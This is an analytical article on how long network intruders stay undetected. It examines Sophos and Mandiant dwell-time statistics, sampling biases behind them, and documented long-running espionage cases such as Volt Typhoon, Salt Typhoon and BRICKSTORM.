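Sophos' *It takes two* (2025) provides the most direct comparison between organisations with and without continuous monitoring. It covers 413 cases from 2024. Based on the published percentages, about 120 came from Sophos' incident response team and about 290 from its managed detection and response (MDR) customers.

| | Incident response | MDR |
|---|---|---|
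| Median, all cases | 7 days | 1 day |
| Median, ransomware | 4 days | 3 days |
| Median, other cases | 11.5 days | 1 day |
| Ransomware share | 65% | 29% |
| Cases with missing logs | 66% | 39% |
| Cases without multifactor authentication | 66% | 62% |

The overall MDR median comes from Brenner's *MDR vs IR*, which also gives 7 days for ransomware in incident response cases. Sophos's own figure for those cases is 4 days, and Brenner seems to have repeated the overall median instead.

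Monitoring makes little difference to ransomware dwell time in these data. Sophos attributes this to steps in the attack, such as copying out the data, that take a certain amount of time whoever the victim is. Almost all of the gap between incident response clients and MDR customers comes from non-ransomware cases, where the median was 11.5 days for incident response clients and one day for MDR customers.

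There is little evidence in the data that customers who buy monitoring are simply more careful. Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, was missing about as often in both groups, and stolen credentials were the leading root cause in both. Sophos's lists of the ten most common attack tools in each group overlapped by 60 percent, so the attackers were probably similar too. One MDR customer was still using a VPN appliance with 14-year-old software. Sophos's team stopped an intruder who came in through it, but the customer needed two months to install the patches. Nine days after the team closed the case, a ransomware gang used the same VPN and encrypted the customer's whole network.

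The way cases enter the data is a bigger problem. Incident response clients call Sophos after noticing that something is wrong, whereas Sophos alerts MDR customers in almost all cases. An intrusion that the MDR team stops on the first day might never become a case at an organisation without monitoring, because the intruder might lose interest or staff might delete the malware and do nothing more. Sophos' *2023 Active Adversary Report for Business Leaders* (2023) explains that ransomware is always common in incident response data because it is the most visible and destructive kind of attack and often needs the most expert help. The incident response group therefore lacks many of the short, minor intrusions that lower the MDR median.

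Early detection also changes how Sophos classifies an attack. If its analysts stop a ransomware gang before it encrypts anything, Sophos labels the case a "network breach" and counts it among the cases without ransomware. So some of the one-day cases in the MDR column are interrupted ransomware attacks, and comparing them with intrusions that went unnoticed for 11.5 days exaggerates the benefit of MDR. The same reclassification complicates Mandiant's split between ransomware and other cases, because better defence can lower the ransomware share.

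Missing logs have the opposite effect, because they shorten measured dwell times and are more common in the incident response cases. Overall, monitoring very probably shortens dwell times, but by less than the observed sevenfold difference.

Changes in attackers' tools provide some independent evidence of better detection. Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing program that criminals often misuse, was the tool Sophos saw most often from 2020 to 2022, but it appeared in only 7.5 percent of the company's cases in 2024. Sophos believes better prevention and detection drove attackers away from it. Mandiant found the program's Beacon backdoor in more than a quarter of its investigations in 2021, but in only 2 percent in 2025. These declines don't prove that defenders now notice more intrusions, because many attackers switched to legitimate administrative tools that are harder to recognise.

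### Attackers may hurry because defenders improved

Better defence can also change how attackers behave. Nick Richard, a senior manager at Mandiant Intelligence, told TechTarget that the drop in ransomware dwell time from nine days to five might reflect gangs trying to demand payment sooner because their risk of exposure had grown. Sophos (2023) came to a similar view of its own cases, in which the median ransomware dwell time had fallen by 44 percent in a year, to five days. Sophos also thought many of the attackers were well practised and some had learned from the Conti gang's internal documents, which leaked in early 2022.

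If Richard is right, some of the fall that looks like a change in attacks is an indirect result of better defence. The published medians support this theory only modestly. Growing pressure from defenders should make ransomware attacks faster year after year, but Mandiant's median went from 5 days to 9, back to 5 and then to 6. Sophos's figures fell more steadily, but attackers would also get faster with practice.

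Stuart McKenzie of Mandiant also credited both better defenders and more brazen attackers when the overall median fell to 16 days in 2022, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Intrusion Detection Time at an All-Time Low* (2023). Brazen attackers who make more noise are easier to detect, so dwell times would fall even if defenders did not improve.

### The 2025 rise and other changes of mix

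In the executive summary of its latest report, Mandiant attributes the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days mainly to more espionage and North Korean IT worker cases, two categories that each had a median of 122 days. Espionage groups also rose from 8 to 16 percent of the groups it observed.

A modest number of such cases would be enough to raise the median from 11 to 14 days, because few intrusions last about that long. If cases were as sparse in the three days after day 11 as in the four days before it, replacing 7 of every 100 with intrusions that lasted for months would raise the median that much. The fall in ransomware's share from 21 to 13 percent would also have raised the median, probably by about a day.

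In its announcement of the same report, Mandiant explains the longer median somewhat differently, saying it probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. That would mean dwell times had lengthened within types of case, not only that the mix of cases had changed. To show this, Mandiant would need comparable 2024 medians for espionage and IT worker cases. The number of espionage cases could also have risen because investigators had become better at finding them, in which case improved detection would have raised the median.

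Sophos's headline median moved in the other direction, falling from four days to two in 2024. Channel Insider's *Sophos Releases 2025 Active Adversary Report, ID’s Top Risks* (2025) reports that this was primarily because the company had added MDR cases. If the earlier four-day median came only from incident response cases, as Sophos's data did in previous years, the median for those cases rose from four days to seven.

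### What data would separate the causes

Mandiant could settle much of the question by publishing the number of cases and the distribution of dwell times for each type of attack in each year. Anyone could then calculate what the overall median would have been if the mix of attack types had never changed. If the median still fell, changes in the mix could not be the whole explanation. Demographers use the same method when they apply a single age structure to a young country and an old one to compare their death rates.

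The calculation would also need to treat ransom notes differently from detections. A ransom note on the fifth day shows that nobody had noticed the intruder before then, but not how long the victim would otherwise have taken. A better measure is the detection rate, the chance that someone notices a still-undetected intrusion on a given day. Suppose 100 intrusions are undetected at the start of a day, and that day victims or outside parties notice four and attackers announce ten. The detection rate is 4 percent. The ten announced intrusions count among the 100 but not as detections, and the calculation for later days leaves them out.

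If the rate rose over the years within each type of attack, either defenders had improved or attackers had become easier to notice. If it stayed the same while ransom notes became more common, the median would have fallen because more attackers announced themselves. Sophos's public file of its 2024 cases might allow a first attempt at this comparison, but explaining a fall that began in 2011 would take many years of such data.

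Controlled tests could measure the defenders more directly by keeping the attacks the same while the defences change. A red team could attack the same organisations every year with the same techniques, some loud and some quiet, and record how long each organisation took to notice. To measure the effect of MDR, researchers could choose at random which organisations receive the service first, then run the same tests on those organisations and on the ones still waiting.

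## How many intrusions do the figures miss?

Nobody knows, because every dwell time comes from an intrusion that somebody found. The figures leave out intruders who are still hidden, and may never include those who left before anybody noticed. A rough estimate exists for zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before its public disclosure. When two researchers searched old antivirus records, about 60 percent of the zero-day attacks they found were new to analysts. The share of ordinary intrusions that goes unseen could be higher or lower. It is easier to work out how the missing cases distort the published figures, and most of the distortions make dwell times look too short.

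### Intruders who leave first

Suppose that on any day, each quiet intruder has a 1 in 400 chance of being noticed. An intruder who never left would then last 400 days on average. Suppose also that each has a 1 in 200 chance per day of leaving with what they came for, and that their traces soon disappear. Intruders are then twice as likely to leave as to be noticed, so victims discover only a third of them. The average dwell time of that third is

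1 / (1/400 + 1/200) = 133 days.

An investigator would report a dwell time of 133 days, although an intruder who stayed would go undetected for three times as long. The reported figure leaves out slow discoveries because most intruders leave before they would be found.

The detection rate also differs greatly between intruders. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2022* (2022) gives a median dwell time of 21 days for the Asia-Pacific region in 2021, but 13 percent of intrusions there had lasted more than three years. If every intruder had faced the same constant detection rate, the share still hidden would have halved every 21 days, and almost none would have lasted three years. So some intruders must be much harder to notice than others, or become harder to notice after the first few weeks. Mandiant notes that intrusions missed at the start can remain undetected. Intruders with a detection rate close to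 zero would hardly ever appear in the case files, however many of them there were.

### Who calls an investigator

An incident response firm sees only the victims who learn of an intrusion, want outside help and can pay for it. The DFIR Report, a website that publishes detailed accounts of intrusions, also covers only some intrusions. In *Year in Review*, its summary of 2022, iiamaleks, kostastsale and samaritan_o (2023) acknowledge that the way they collected their cases may have introduced bias, and they call the cases only a sample of the wider threat landscape.

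This selection can bias dwell times in either direction. Mandiant's large clients attract patient spies, which lengthens its dwell times, but organisations with nobody watching their networks may never learn of an intrusion, which removes some of the longest cases. In 2021, outsiders (including attackers who sent ransom notes) revealed 76 percent of Mandiant's Asia-Pacific cases, up from 48 percent the year before, compared with 40 percent of its cases in the Americas. If the police and security companies in a region rarely warn victims, many long intrusions there will never become cases, and the region's median dwell time may be too low.

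### Starts that expired logs hide

If quiet intrusions last 400 days on average and the chance of detection is the same every day, about 80 percent of them last longer than the 90 days for which many organisations keep logs. If no older traces survived, investigators would record each of those intrusions as lasting 90 days, and the recorded average would be 81 days instead of 400.

This would not affect Mandiant's overall median of 14 days, because a case shortened to 90 days is still longer than the median. It could lower the mean and the medians for slow types of intrusion. But the median for espionage in 2025 was 122 days, so investigators must have found evidence more than 90 days old in at least half of those cases.

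Such evidence can come from records kept for reasons other than security. In one case, Windows security logs were too incomplete for Mandiant to follow an intruder from machine to machine, so its investigators used a database in which Windows servers keep up to three years of user logins. Edge devices offer fewer alternative records, and Mandiant warns that they often leave too little evidence even to confirm an attacker's presence. Intrusions that can't be confirmed may be missing from the figures.

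Mandiant also points out that the value of old logs depends on how long an organisation expects an intruder to stay. This can become circular. If an organisation keeps only 90 days of logs because the median dwell time is two weeks, its investigators will find it harder to establish that an intrusion lasted more than 90 days.

### Growth makes dwell times look shorter

Intrusions discovered this year include short ones that began recently and long ones that began years ago. If fewer intrusions began in those earlier years, there are fewer long ones to discover now. Growth in the number of intrusions therefore makes short ones over-represented among those discovered, even if intrusions take as long to notice as before.

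Suppose again that quiet intrusions last 400 days on average, with a constant detection rate, and that the number of new ones has been doubling every year. Two things reduce the number of intrusions discovered today after *u* days:

- Only a share e^(−*u*/400) of those that began *u* days ago have lasted until today.
- The number that began *u* days ago was smaller than the number beginning today by a factor of e^(−*u* × ln 2/365), which is one half when *u* is 365.

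Multiplying the two factors adds the rates in their exponents. The average dwell time of the intrusions discovered is therefore

1 / (1/400 + ln 2/365) = 1 / (0.00250 + 0.00190) = 227 days.

This is 43 percent less than 400 days, and someone who saw only the discovered cases might credit defenders with the difference. Growth has little effect on the average for short intrusions. If they last 10 days on average, the same doubling lowers the figure only to 9.8 days. A decline in new intrusions raises the average. If the number of quiet intrusions had been falling by 20 percent a year for a long time, those discovered would average about 529 days.

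The actual growth in espionage intrusions is unclear. Between 2024 and 2025, espionage groups doubled as a share of the groups Mandiant observed, but the number of espionage intrusions may not have doubled, and a single year's change would affect the reported median less than steady doubling would. If espionage intrusions had been doubling every year and their detection rate was constant, the reported median of 122 days would correspond to a true median of about 183 days.

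### Cases found and intruders present

Even a complete list of intrusions would give a misleading picture of who is inside networks on a given day. Suppose that 100 intrusions begin every year, of which 90 last 10 days and 10 last 400 days. The median intrusion lasts 10 days. But the short intrusions add up to 900 days of an intruder's presence (90 × 10) and the long ones to 4,000 (10 × 400), about 82 percent of the total. On an average day, about 13 intruders are present, and about 11 of them are in intrusions that last 400 days.

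In hospitals, too, most patients admitted during a year may go home within days, while long-stay patients fill many of the beds on any one night. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling, because the chance of finding a patient in the hospital, or an intruder in a network, on a random day is proportional to how long they stay.

The table applies the calculation to Mandiant's published dwell times for 2025. The average lengths are assumptions, mostly near the middle of each band. The table uses two years for cases of one to five years, because the shorter ones are probably more common, and the minimum for the longest cases.

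| Dwell time | Share of cases | Assumed average (days) | Intruder-days per 100 cases | Share of intruder-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 week | 41.5% | 4 | 166 | 2% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% | 19 | 382 | 4% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 26.7% | 106 | 2,830 | 30% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 5.6% | 274 | 1,534 | 16% |
| 1 to 5 years | 5.8% | 730 | 4,234 | 45% |
| 5 years or more | 0.2% | 1,826 | 365 | 4% |

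Cases longer than six months make up less than 12 percent of the total but almost two thirds of the intruder-days. They would still account for 38 percent of intruder-days if each lasted the shortest time in its band and every other case lasted the longest. Intrusions discovered within a week make up 41.5 percent of cases but only about 2 percent of intruder-days.

These estimates assume that the number and mix of intrusions had been steady for several years. Mandiant counts days until detection, so some of those days may come after the intruder had left. The table omits intruders whom nobody ever finds. They probably stay longer than average, so the true share of long-term intruders is likely higher.

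The share of cases longer than a year fell from 21 percent in 2019 to 8 percent in 2021 and 6 percent in 2025. (SecurityWeek described the 2021 cases as longer than a year and a half, but the threshold in Mandiant's report is one year, which lowers the minimum possible mean for 2021 from 68 days to 61.) Mandiant interprets the long-term change in the distribution as a sign that dwell times are getting shorter. That is probably right for intrusions that investigators are good at finding, but the share would also fall if the most patient intruders had moved to devices where investigators rarely find them.

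### Zero-day attacks in old antivirus records

Researchers can find attacks that went unseen by keeping records of everything and searching them again once they know what to look for. Bilge and Dumitras (2013) did this in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, using data from the antivirus company Symantec. Customers who agreed to share data had supplied records of the program files downloaded on 11 million computers since February 2008. These records covered about 300 million different files, including hostile ones that no antivirus product recognised at the time.

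The researchers used Symantec's catalogue of threats to identify malware that exploited publicly disclosed software flaws. They took the digital fingerprints of those files from 225 million antivirus detections, then searched for the same fingerprints in the download history. They counted a zero-day attack if a file had reached someone's computer before the flaw it exploited was disclosed.

They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in this way, all disclosed between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously linked 11 of them to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. Dumitraș's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* gives a median of eight months and a range from 19 days to 30 months.

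These durations run from a file's first appearance on any computer in the data to the public disclosure of the flaw, so they don't measure any one victim's dwell time. If attackers used a flaw against a different victim each month for a year, the duration would be a year, even if no victim had an intruder for that long. The durations are also lower bounds, because the first victim may not have been a Symantec customer and the data began in 2008.

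The study allows a rough estimate of how many zero-day attacks went unseen. Symantec's analysts had listed 43 exploited flaws for the same four years, including 7 of the 18, or 39 percent. If they had also caught 39 percent of all such flaws, the total would be about 110 (43 / 0.39). Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many in a later catch are marked. Bilge and Dumitras suggested there were "perhaps more than twice as many" zero-day attacks as people had thought, but did not calculate a total.

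Because the sample contains only 18 flaws, the true share could easily be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, which gives a total between about 70 and 215. The estimate also assumes that the analysts were as likely to catch the flaws on the researchers' list as any others. But the automated search missed about eight known flaws a year, including those exploited through web pages or by malware that changes its own code. The estimate would be too high if the analysts and the search tended to catch different kinds of flaws, since their lists would overlap less, and too low if both tended to miss the same quiet attacks. The search also could not find flaws that were never publicly disclosed.

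Both may well miss carefully targeted attacks. *Command & Control* (Gardiner, Cova and Nagaraja, 2014), a review of how intruders communicate with the machines they control, explains that the files used in a targeted attack tend to be unique to the target. Security companies may give rare files a lower priority, and researchers are less likely to write detection rules for them. The search depended on such rules, because it could start only from files that Symantec had eventually recognised. But Bilge and Dumitras note that a tool scoring files by how common they are can treat a rare file as suspicious, so being unique doesn't always help the attacker.

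The estimate therefore applies to one kind of attack on Windows computers more than a decade ago. It is good evidence that experts can miss more than half of what later turns up in the records, but it does not show what share of today's intrusions go undetected.

### Hijacked work accounts

An intruder who has an employee's password may not need malware, so a search for hostile files would miss them. Shah, Ho and colleagues looked for such intruders in Microsoft Office 365 login records (*A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts*, 2020). They started with 989 accounts that detectors from the security company Barracuda had flagged and the employers' staff had confirmed as hijacked.

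The researchers separated the attacker's logins from the employee's by profiling each employee's usual locations and devices. They attributed a login to the attacker if it came from a new country, or from a new type of device in a new state or province. In a check of 20 accounts, 94 percent of these attributions were correct. Six organisations had supplied most of the usable accounts, so the researchers drew a more even sample of 159 accounts from 111 organisations. Attackers were active for at least a day in 51 percent of these accounts and for at least a week in 37 percent.

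These are minimum durations of activity, measured from the attacker's first identified login to the last. The researchers looked only at the month before and the month after Barracuda's first alert, so no attacker could appear to be active for longer than about two months. They built each employee's profile from the month before that period, assuming the attacker had not yet arrived. This makes the method least able to recognise the attackers who had been there longest, because any foreign country they had already been logging in from would become part of the profile, and their later logins from there would look normal.

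Careful attackers were also more likely to be missing from the sample. The rules found no attacker logins in 60 accounts that Barracuda and the employer had both concluded were hijacked. In six of the ten that the researchers examined, the attacker had logged in only from places close to the employee's usual ones. Barracuda had flagged those accounts for some other reason, but the study has no information on hijacked accounts that the detectors never flagged.

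### A second intruder in the same network

Mandiant found more than one group of intruders in 15 percent of victims' networks in 2019, 29 percent in 2020 and 25 percent in 2021. Sometimes a conspicuous intruder leads investigators to a hidden one.

In one such case, an antivirus alert on a company's email server led to the discovery of a common type of miner. Mandiant's investigators then found two state-backed groups that had entered through the same software flaw, one in February 2020 and the other in June. The investigation took place in 2021, after another flaw was disclosed that March, so the first group had broken in about a year or more earlier. That group had reached more than 30 machines on the network.

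The investigators could trace the two groups because the company had kept its email server logs for over 240 days, more than ten times the 2020 median dwell time. With ordinary 90-day logs, they might have removed the miner and closed the case without noticing the two groups. Mandiant's figures would then have included the minor intrusion but not the two long ones.

Cases like this offer another way to estimate the undetected share, because a thorough search prompted by a noisy intruder can also reveal unrelated intruders whom nobody had noticed. The 25 percent for 2021 overstates how often such searches found one, since it includes groups working as partners and groups that the victim already knew about. But investigators can miss quiet intruders, especially where logs are short, so the share of these networks with a hidden intruder could be higher than the share in which Mandiant found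 one. Hidden intruders are probably more common in these networks than in others, because each had already let in at least one intruder, often through a flaw that others were exploiting at the same time.

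## How long do the stealthiest known intrusions last?

US government agencies say intruders have kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Most espionage intrusions end much sooner. Half of those that Mandiant investigated in 2025 lasted 122 days or less, although intrusions with the BRICKSTORM backdoor lasted 393 days on average. The median was also 122 days for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who hide in a different way because their victims employ them.

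The 122 days for espionage are a median, while the 393 days for BRICKSTORM are a mean. If every espionage intrusion had the same constant detection rate, a median of 122 days would correspond to a mean of 122 / ln 2 = 176 days. BRICKSTORM intrusions would then have lasted more than twice as long on average as espionage intrusions in general. The real gap may be smaller, because a few very long cases could raise the espionage mean above 176 days.

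### The BRICKSTORM intrusions

The 393-day figure first appeared in *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google, Mandiant's parent company. The report describes intrusions in the United States that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025. The victims were mostly legal firms, technology companies, providers of online software and contractors that run business processes for other companies. Many such organisations hold their customers' data or have access to their customers' systems, so one break-in can lead to others. The report attributes the intrusions to UNC5221, a group with suspected links to China, and to closely related groups.

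The sample is narrow, covering one country, one set of intruders and one investigator's clients. In many cases the intrusion had lasted longer than the victim kept logs, so the true average is probably longer than 393 days.

The intruders put BRICKSTORM mainly on network appliances and on the servers that manage an organisation's virtual machines. EDR software usually can't run on these systems, and many organisations leave them out of their inventories and central logs. The intruders often named the program to suit the device. They typically worked through one copy and kept two or more other devices in reserve in case the victim found that copy.

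Mandiant also found no domain that controlled BRICKSTORM at more than one victim, so an organisation could not find its own intruder by searching for domains from another victim's case. In several cases the intruders had already deleted the backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups.

At one victim, the intruders installed a new copy after the investigation had begun, with a timer that kept it silent until a date months ahead, when the investigators might have left. Dwell time had already ended because the victim knew about the intrusion, but the intruders were still trying to stay.

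### Documented cases

The durations below are not all measured in the same way, and some describe a campaign instead of a single victim.

| Case | Start | Discovery | Duration | Who noticed | Clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon, some US infrastructure networks | 2019 or earlier | By February 2024 | At least 5 years | US agencies reported it | Evidence from incident response |
| Volt Typhoon, Littleton utility | February 2023 | November 2023 | 9 to 10 months | FBI | Warning to the utility |
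| Salt Typhoon, US telecoms | 2022 or 2023 | Around spring 2024 | 1 to 2 years (campaign) | US agencies | Activity on federal networks |
| Starwood, later part of Marriott | 2014 | September 2018 | About 4 years | Marriott | Alert about a database query |
| University of Nebraska Medical Center | 20 September 2023 | 18 February 2026 | 882 days | The victim | News of a software flaw |
| Unnamed medical research institution | September 2023 | Not public | More than 1 year | Google | Google's investigation of the campaign |

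The five-year figure comes from *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and their partners. Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored group that has broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies judge with high confidence that it aims to be able to disrupt those services in a crisis, which requires it to keep access for years without doing anything conspicuous.

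The agencies reported only "indications" of access lasting at least five years in "some" networks. The group also returned repeatedly to the same organisations to check and renew its access, so some of the five years could consist of separate break-ins. There is better evidence of a long stay in one network, where the group probably copied the database of user accounts and scrambled passwords from three servers over four years.

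The dates for the utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, are more precise, but they suggest that the dwell time was slightly shorter than the published duration. CyberInsider's *Chinese State Hackers Maintained Year-Long Access to U.S. Electric Utility Network* reports that the intruders had access for more than 300 days, starting in February 2023, and that the FBI warned the utility just before Thanksgiving that year. Thanksgiving was only 295 days after 1 February. If these dates are right, the dwell time was under 300 days, and the longer figure must include some time after the warning. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* gives a similar length.

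The published duration for Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, covers its whole campaign. Nextgov/FCW's *Salt Typhoon breach was first detected on federal networks, CISA head says* (2025) reports that the campaign probably ran for one to two years before its discovery and reached nine American telecommunications providers. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reports that the investigation began in late spring 2024, which would put the campaign's start in 2022 or 2023. A provider that the group entered in the last month before discovery would have had a dwell time of weeks.

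A later advisory, NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from 13 countries issued jointly, traces the activity further back, to at least 2021. But it covers operations around the world that only partly overlap with what security companies call Salt Typhoon, so it doesn't show that anyone was inside an American provider for three years. The agencies also say that how the intruders first got in is a critical gap in their information, so they cannot date many of the individual intrusions well.

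In November 2018, the hotel company Marriott announced that intruders had entered the reservation system of Starwood, another hotel company, in 2014. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016 and took another two years to notice them. An acquisition can expose old intruders, as it did in a record number of Mandiant's 2011 cases, but only if the buyer searches the right systems.

The Nebraska case has exact dates but very little other evidence. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Notice of REDCap data security incident*, someone had unauthorised access to REDCap, a program for managing research data, for 867 days, from 20 September 2023 to 3 February 2026. The center took REDCap offline as soon as it learned of a flaw in the program, and its investigation established on 18 February that there had been an intrusion. The dwell time is 882 days if counted to that date. The investigators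 could not tell whether the intruder had looked at any personal information.

The last row may describe the same intrusion. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes a Chinese espionage group that broke into REDCap servers at several organisations in the United States and Canada. At one medical research institution, the group entered in September 2023 and was still active in November 2025. The software, the kind of institution and the starting month all match the Nebraska case, but Google has not named the victims and the Nebraska notice does not name an intruder. Counting both could therefore count one intrusion twice.

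### What the long intrusions have in common

Many of these intruders worked from devices that nobody was watching. CISA (2025) describes the routers that Salt Typhoon and related groups used as hard to monitor. Some of the groups' changes to those routers also made outside connections look internal in the logs. Littleton had a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid* (2025), a case study by Dragos, which sold the utility its monitoring system, lists limited visibility of the industrial network and a lack of specialist staff among the utility's difficulties. Dragos has a commercial reason to stress both, but the utility received an outside warning before the system was fully running, which fits that description.

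The intruders also commonly use valid accounts, because these let their activity pass for an administrator's. In some cases, Volt Typhoon may have avoided using stolen accounts outside normal working hours. In the REDCap campaign, the intruders collected passwords for more than a year before using one to take over an administrator's account at the institution.

Long intrusions often involve little activity. Once Volt Typhoon had valid accounts, it did almost nothing except learn about the network and renew its stolen passwords. The REDCap group waited three months before it installed its main malware, which then survived software upgrades. The group later created a mail rule that silently copied messages on chosen subjects to an outside account. The rule's name was misspelled "Patroit", so an administrator who read the list of rules might have noticed it.

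Intruders can stay undetected without keeping their activity low, though. Salt Typhoon gained access to large amounts of telecommunications records, and the Starwood intruders reached a database with hundreds of millions of guest records. Large telecommunications providers and hotel chains move so much data every day that even a large theft can be hard to notice, particularly if nobody monitors the device through which the data leaves.

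None of the intruders in the table revealed themselves by making a demand, which most clearly separates these cases from ransomware. Ransomware gangs also use stolen passwords and built-in tools, but Mandiant's median dwell times for their attacks have stayed between five and nine days since 2020. If a gang never sent a ransom note or locked any data, some of its intrusions might last for months too.

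The other shared features are weaker evidence about what makes an intrusion last. Many espionage intrusions that ended within weeks probably also involved valid accounts and unmonitored devices, and nobody has published a comparison of short and long cases by the same groups. BRICKSTORM comes closest to one, because the intruders deliberately chose devices without EDR and stayed longer than espionage intruders usually do. But they were also unusually skilled and careful, so the choice of device may explain only part of the difference.

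### What a state's resources add

Some of these methods require substantial resources. The BRICKSTORM group used a zero-day attack in at least one case and kept developing its malware, adapting versions to different victims. Both this group and the REDCap group could route their traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers, which made connections appear to come from ordinary places. Volt Typhoon studied its targets' networks, security measures and key staff before breaking in. A small criminal group could do some of this, but would struggle to do all of it at many organisations for years.

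State support may help intruders most by funding them while they wait. Volt Typhoon earned nothing from the access it kept for five years. A criminal group with wages to pay needs income much sooner. To earn it from a victim, the group usually has to demand payment, sell the stolen data or sell the access, and any of these can lead to discovery. A group with very low costs could afford to wait without state support.

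Much of the rest is easy to obtain. According to NSA, the groups in the telecommunications campaign had considerable success with publicly known flaws, and investigators had not seen them use a zero-day attack. One of the flaws listed in the 2025 advisory dates from 2018. Criminals can also get stolen passwords, standard administrative tools and commercial VPN services, and Mandiant reports that financially motivated groups abuse built-in functions the same way spies do.

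How long an intruder stays hidden depends as much on the victim's weaknesses as on the intruder's skill. CISA notes that some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small organisations with limited security that provided important services to larger ones or to key locations. An intruder needs less skill to stay hidden for a year in such a network than in one that analysts watch every night. The intruders' state backing explains why they wanted access to a small utility, but it may not be the main reason they went unnoticed there.

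### How long intrusions end

Long intrusions often end because of something outside the victim's network. The FBI warned Littleton, Google warned the REDCap victims it found, and the Nebraska medical center began its search after learning of a flaw. Only Marriott's discovery started with an alert from its own security tools. By comparison, victims themselves discovered 52 percent of all intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 cases. Six cases from public reports are weak evidence, and governments and security companies are more likely to publicise intrusions that they found. Still, the difference is unsurprising, because a victim able to notice the intruder would probably have done so sooner.

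The Salt Typhoon discovery shows how such a chain can work. CISA's analysts first saw the group on federal networks, which allowed law enforcement to demand information about servers the intruders had rented. That information, together with tips from industry, led investigators to the telecommunications companies. A CISA official told CyberScoop that none of the victims had detected the activity. The official was answering criticism of the agency and so had a reason to emphasise its role, but Jen Easterly, its director at the time, gave a similar account.

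Features shared between intrusions therefore affect how long each one lasts. If a group uses the same rented server against two victims, discovering one intrusion can expose the other. The BRICKSTORM intruders avoided that link by using separate domains, but their malware still had recognisable features. Mandiant published rules for finding it, and several of its customers found it by applying such rules to their backups. An intrusion discovered this way ends when somebody learns what to look for, whether it began a month or three years earlier.

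Removing intruders can take much longer than finding them. Salt Typhoon still had access to American networks in December 2024, about half a year after the investigation began, and officials did not yet know the full extent of the access. By January 2025 the major providers had announced that the group was gone, but Nextgov/FCW considered it unclear whether the group had lost access everywhere.

### North Korean IT workers

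The IT worker cases have the same median dwell time as espionage, but the two kinds of intrusion are very different. An espionage group has to hide its presence, while a worker hired under a false identity only has to hide who they are. Even large downloads of the company's code can look normal if the worker was hired to write software.

This also means methods for finding hidden malware or stolen passwords may not work. The clues are in the worker's identity and conduct, such as documents that don't match, a different person appearing in an interview, or logins from an unexpected country. Mandiant advises companies to look for unusual identity behaviour among both employees and remote contractors. Recruiters, managers and other staff outside the security department may be better placed to notice these things than the people who read the network logs.

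The worker also earns wages for every month in the job, whereas a spy can leave after copying the right files. This gives the worker a reason to do the job reasonably well and avoid attention. But the worker must also attend meetings, deliver work and receive money, which creates contacts and records that other intruders can avoid. The median of 122 days suggests that these contacts expose many workers fairly quickly, even though their access is legitimate on paper.

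That median may still leave out many of these intrusions. An employer can dismiss a worker for poor performance, or let a contract end, without suspecting a false identity, and no investigator would see the case. It is also unclear when these intrusions begin, which makes them even harder to compare with espionage. The two medians of 122 days are therefore not evidence that the two kinds of intruder are equally hard to find.

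### Famous cases are famous for their length

The Volt Typhoon and Starwood intrusions appear in the table partly because they lasted so long. A three-week intrusion by the same people would have attracted much less attention. These cases show how long an intruder can stay but can't be used to estimate a typical stay.

A calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 100 intrusions begin on the same day, and each has a constant detection rate of 1 in 393 per day, which gives the BRICKSTORM average. With 100 still hidden, the first discovery takes 393/100 days on average. The next takes 393/99 days, and so on, until the last intrusion alone takes another 393 days. The longest of the 100 therefore lasts, on average,

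393 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) = 393 × 5.19 = 2,039 days,

or about five and a half years. Half of the same intrusions would end within 272 days. A report on the longest one would describe an intruder who stayed more than seven times as long as the typical case, although every intruder was equally hard to notice.

If Volt Typhoon broke into about 100 networks and was as hard to notice as the BRICKSTORM group, it is therefore unsurprising that it stayed in a few of them for five years. At the detection rate implied by a 122-day median, the longest of 100 intrusions would last only about two and a half years on average, and it would take roughly 18,000 intrusions for the longest to average five. Unless Volt Typhoon had very many victims, it must have been much harder to notice than the typical espionage intruder, at least in the networks where it stayed longest.

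## Do smaller intrusions stay hidden longer than large campaigns?

Smaller intrusions should stay hidden longer, other things being equal, because each extra victim gives someone another chance to notice. But other things are rarely equal, and a short search found no study that measures the effect in real networks. In the best-documented campaigns, how conspicuous the intruders' activity was mattered more than the number of victims. Thousands of organisations received the SolarWinds backdoor months before anyone recognised it, while defenders noticed the small first phase of the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, in about two weeks.

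### Size, noise and two kinds of duration

An intrusion's size is the number of organisations, machines or accounts the intruder controls, and its noise is how visible each action is. An intruder who copies every mailbox from one server in a night can be easier to notice than one who holds unused passwords at fifty companies.

Kaspersky's *Anatomy of a Cyber World* (2026), a report on the security company's own cases, shows that some actions are easier to detect than others. Its monitoring service detects serious incidents most often when intruders launch specialised attack tools, because launching them is noisy. It attributes very few of these incidents to data theft, which is hard to tell apart from the traffic that controls the malware.

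As with Salt Typhoon, the time a whole campaign stays secret differs from the dwell time in any one network. A campaign is a set of related intrusions by one group, and it stops being secret when somebody notices any of them and recognises what it is. If one of fifty victims does so after a week, the campaign was secret for a week, but the other 49 intrusions could go unnoticed for a year.

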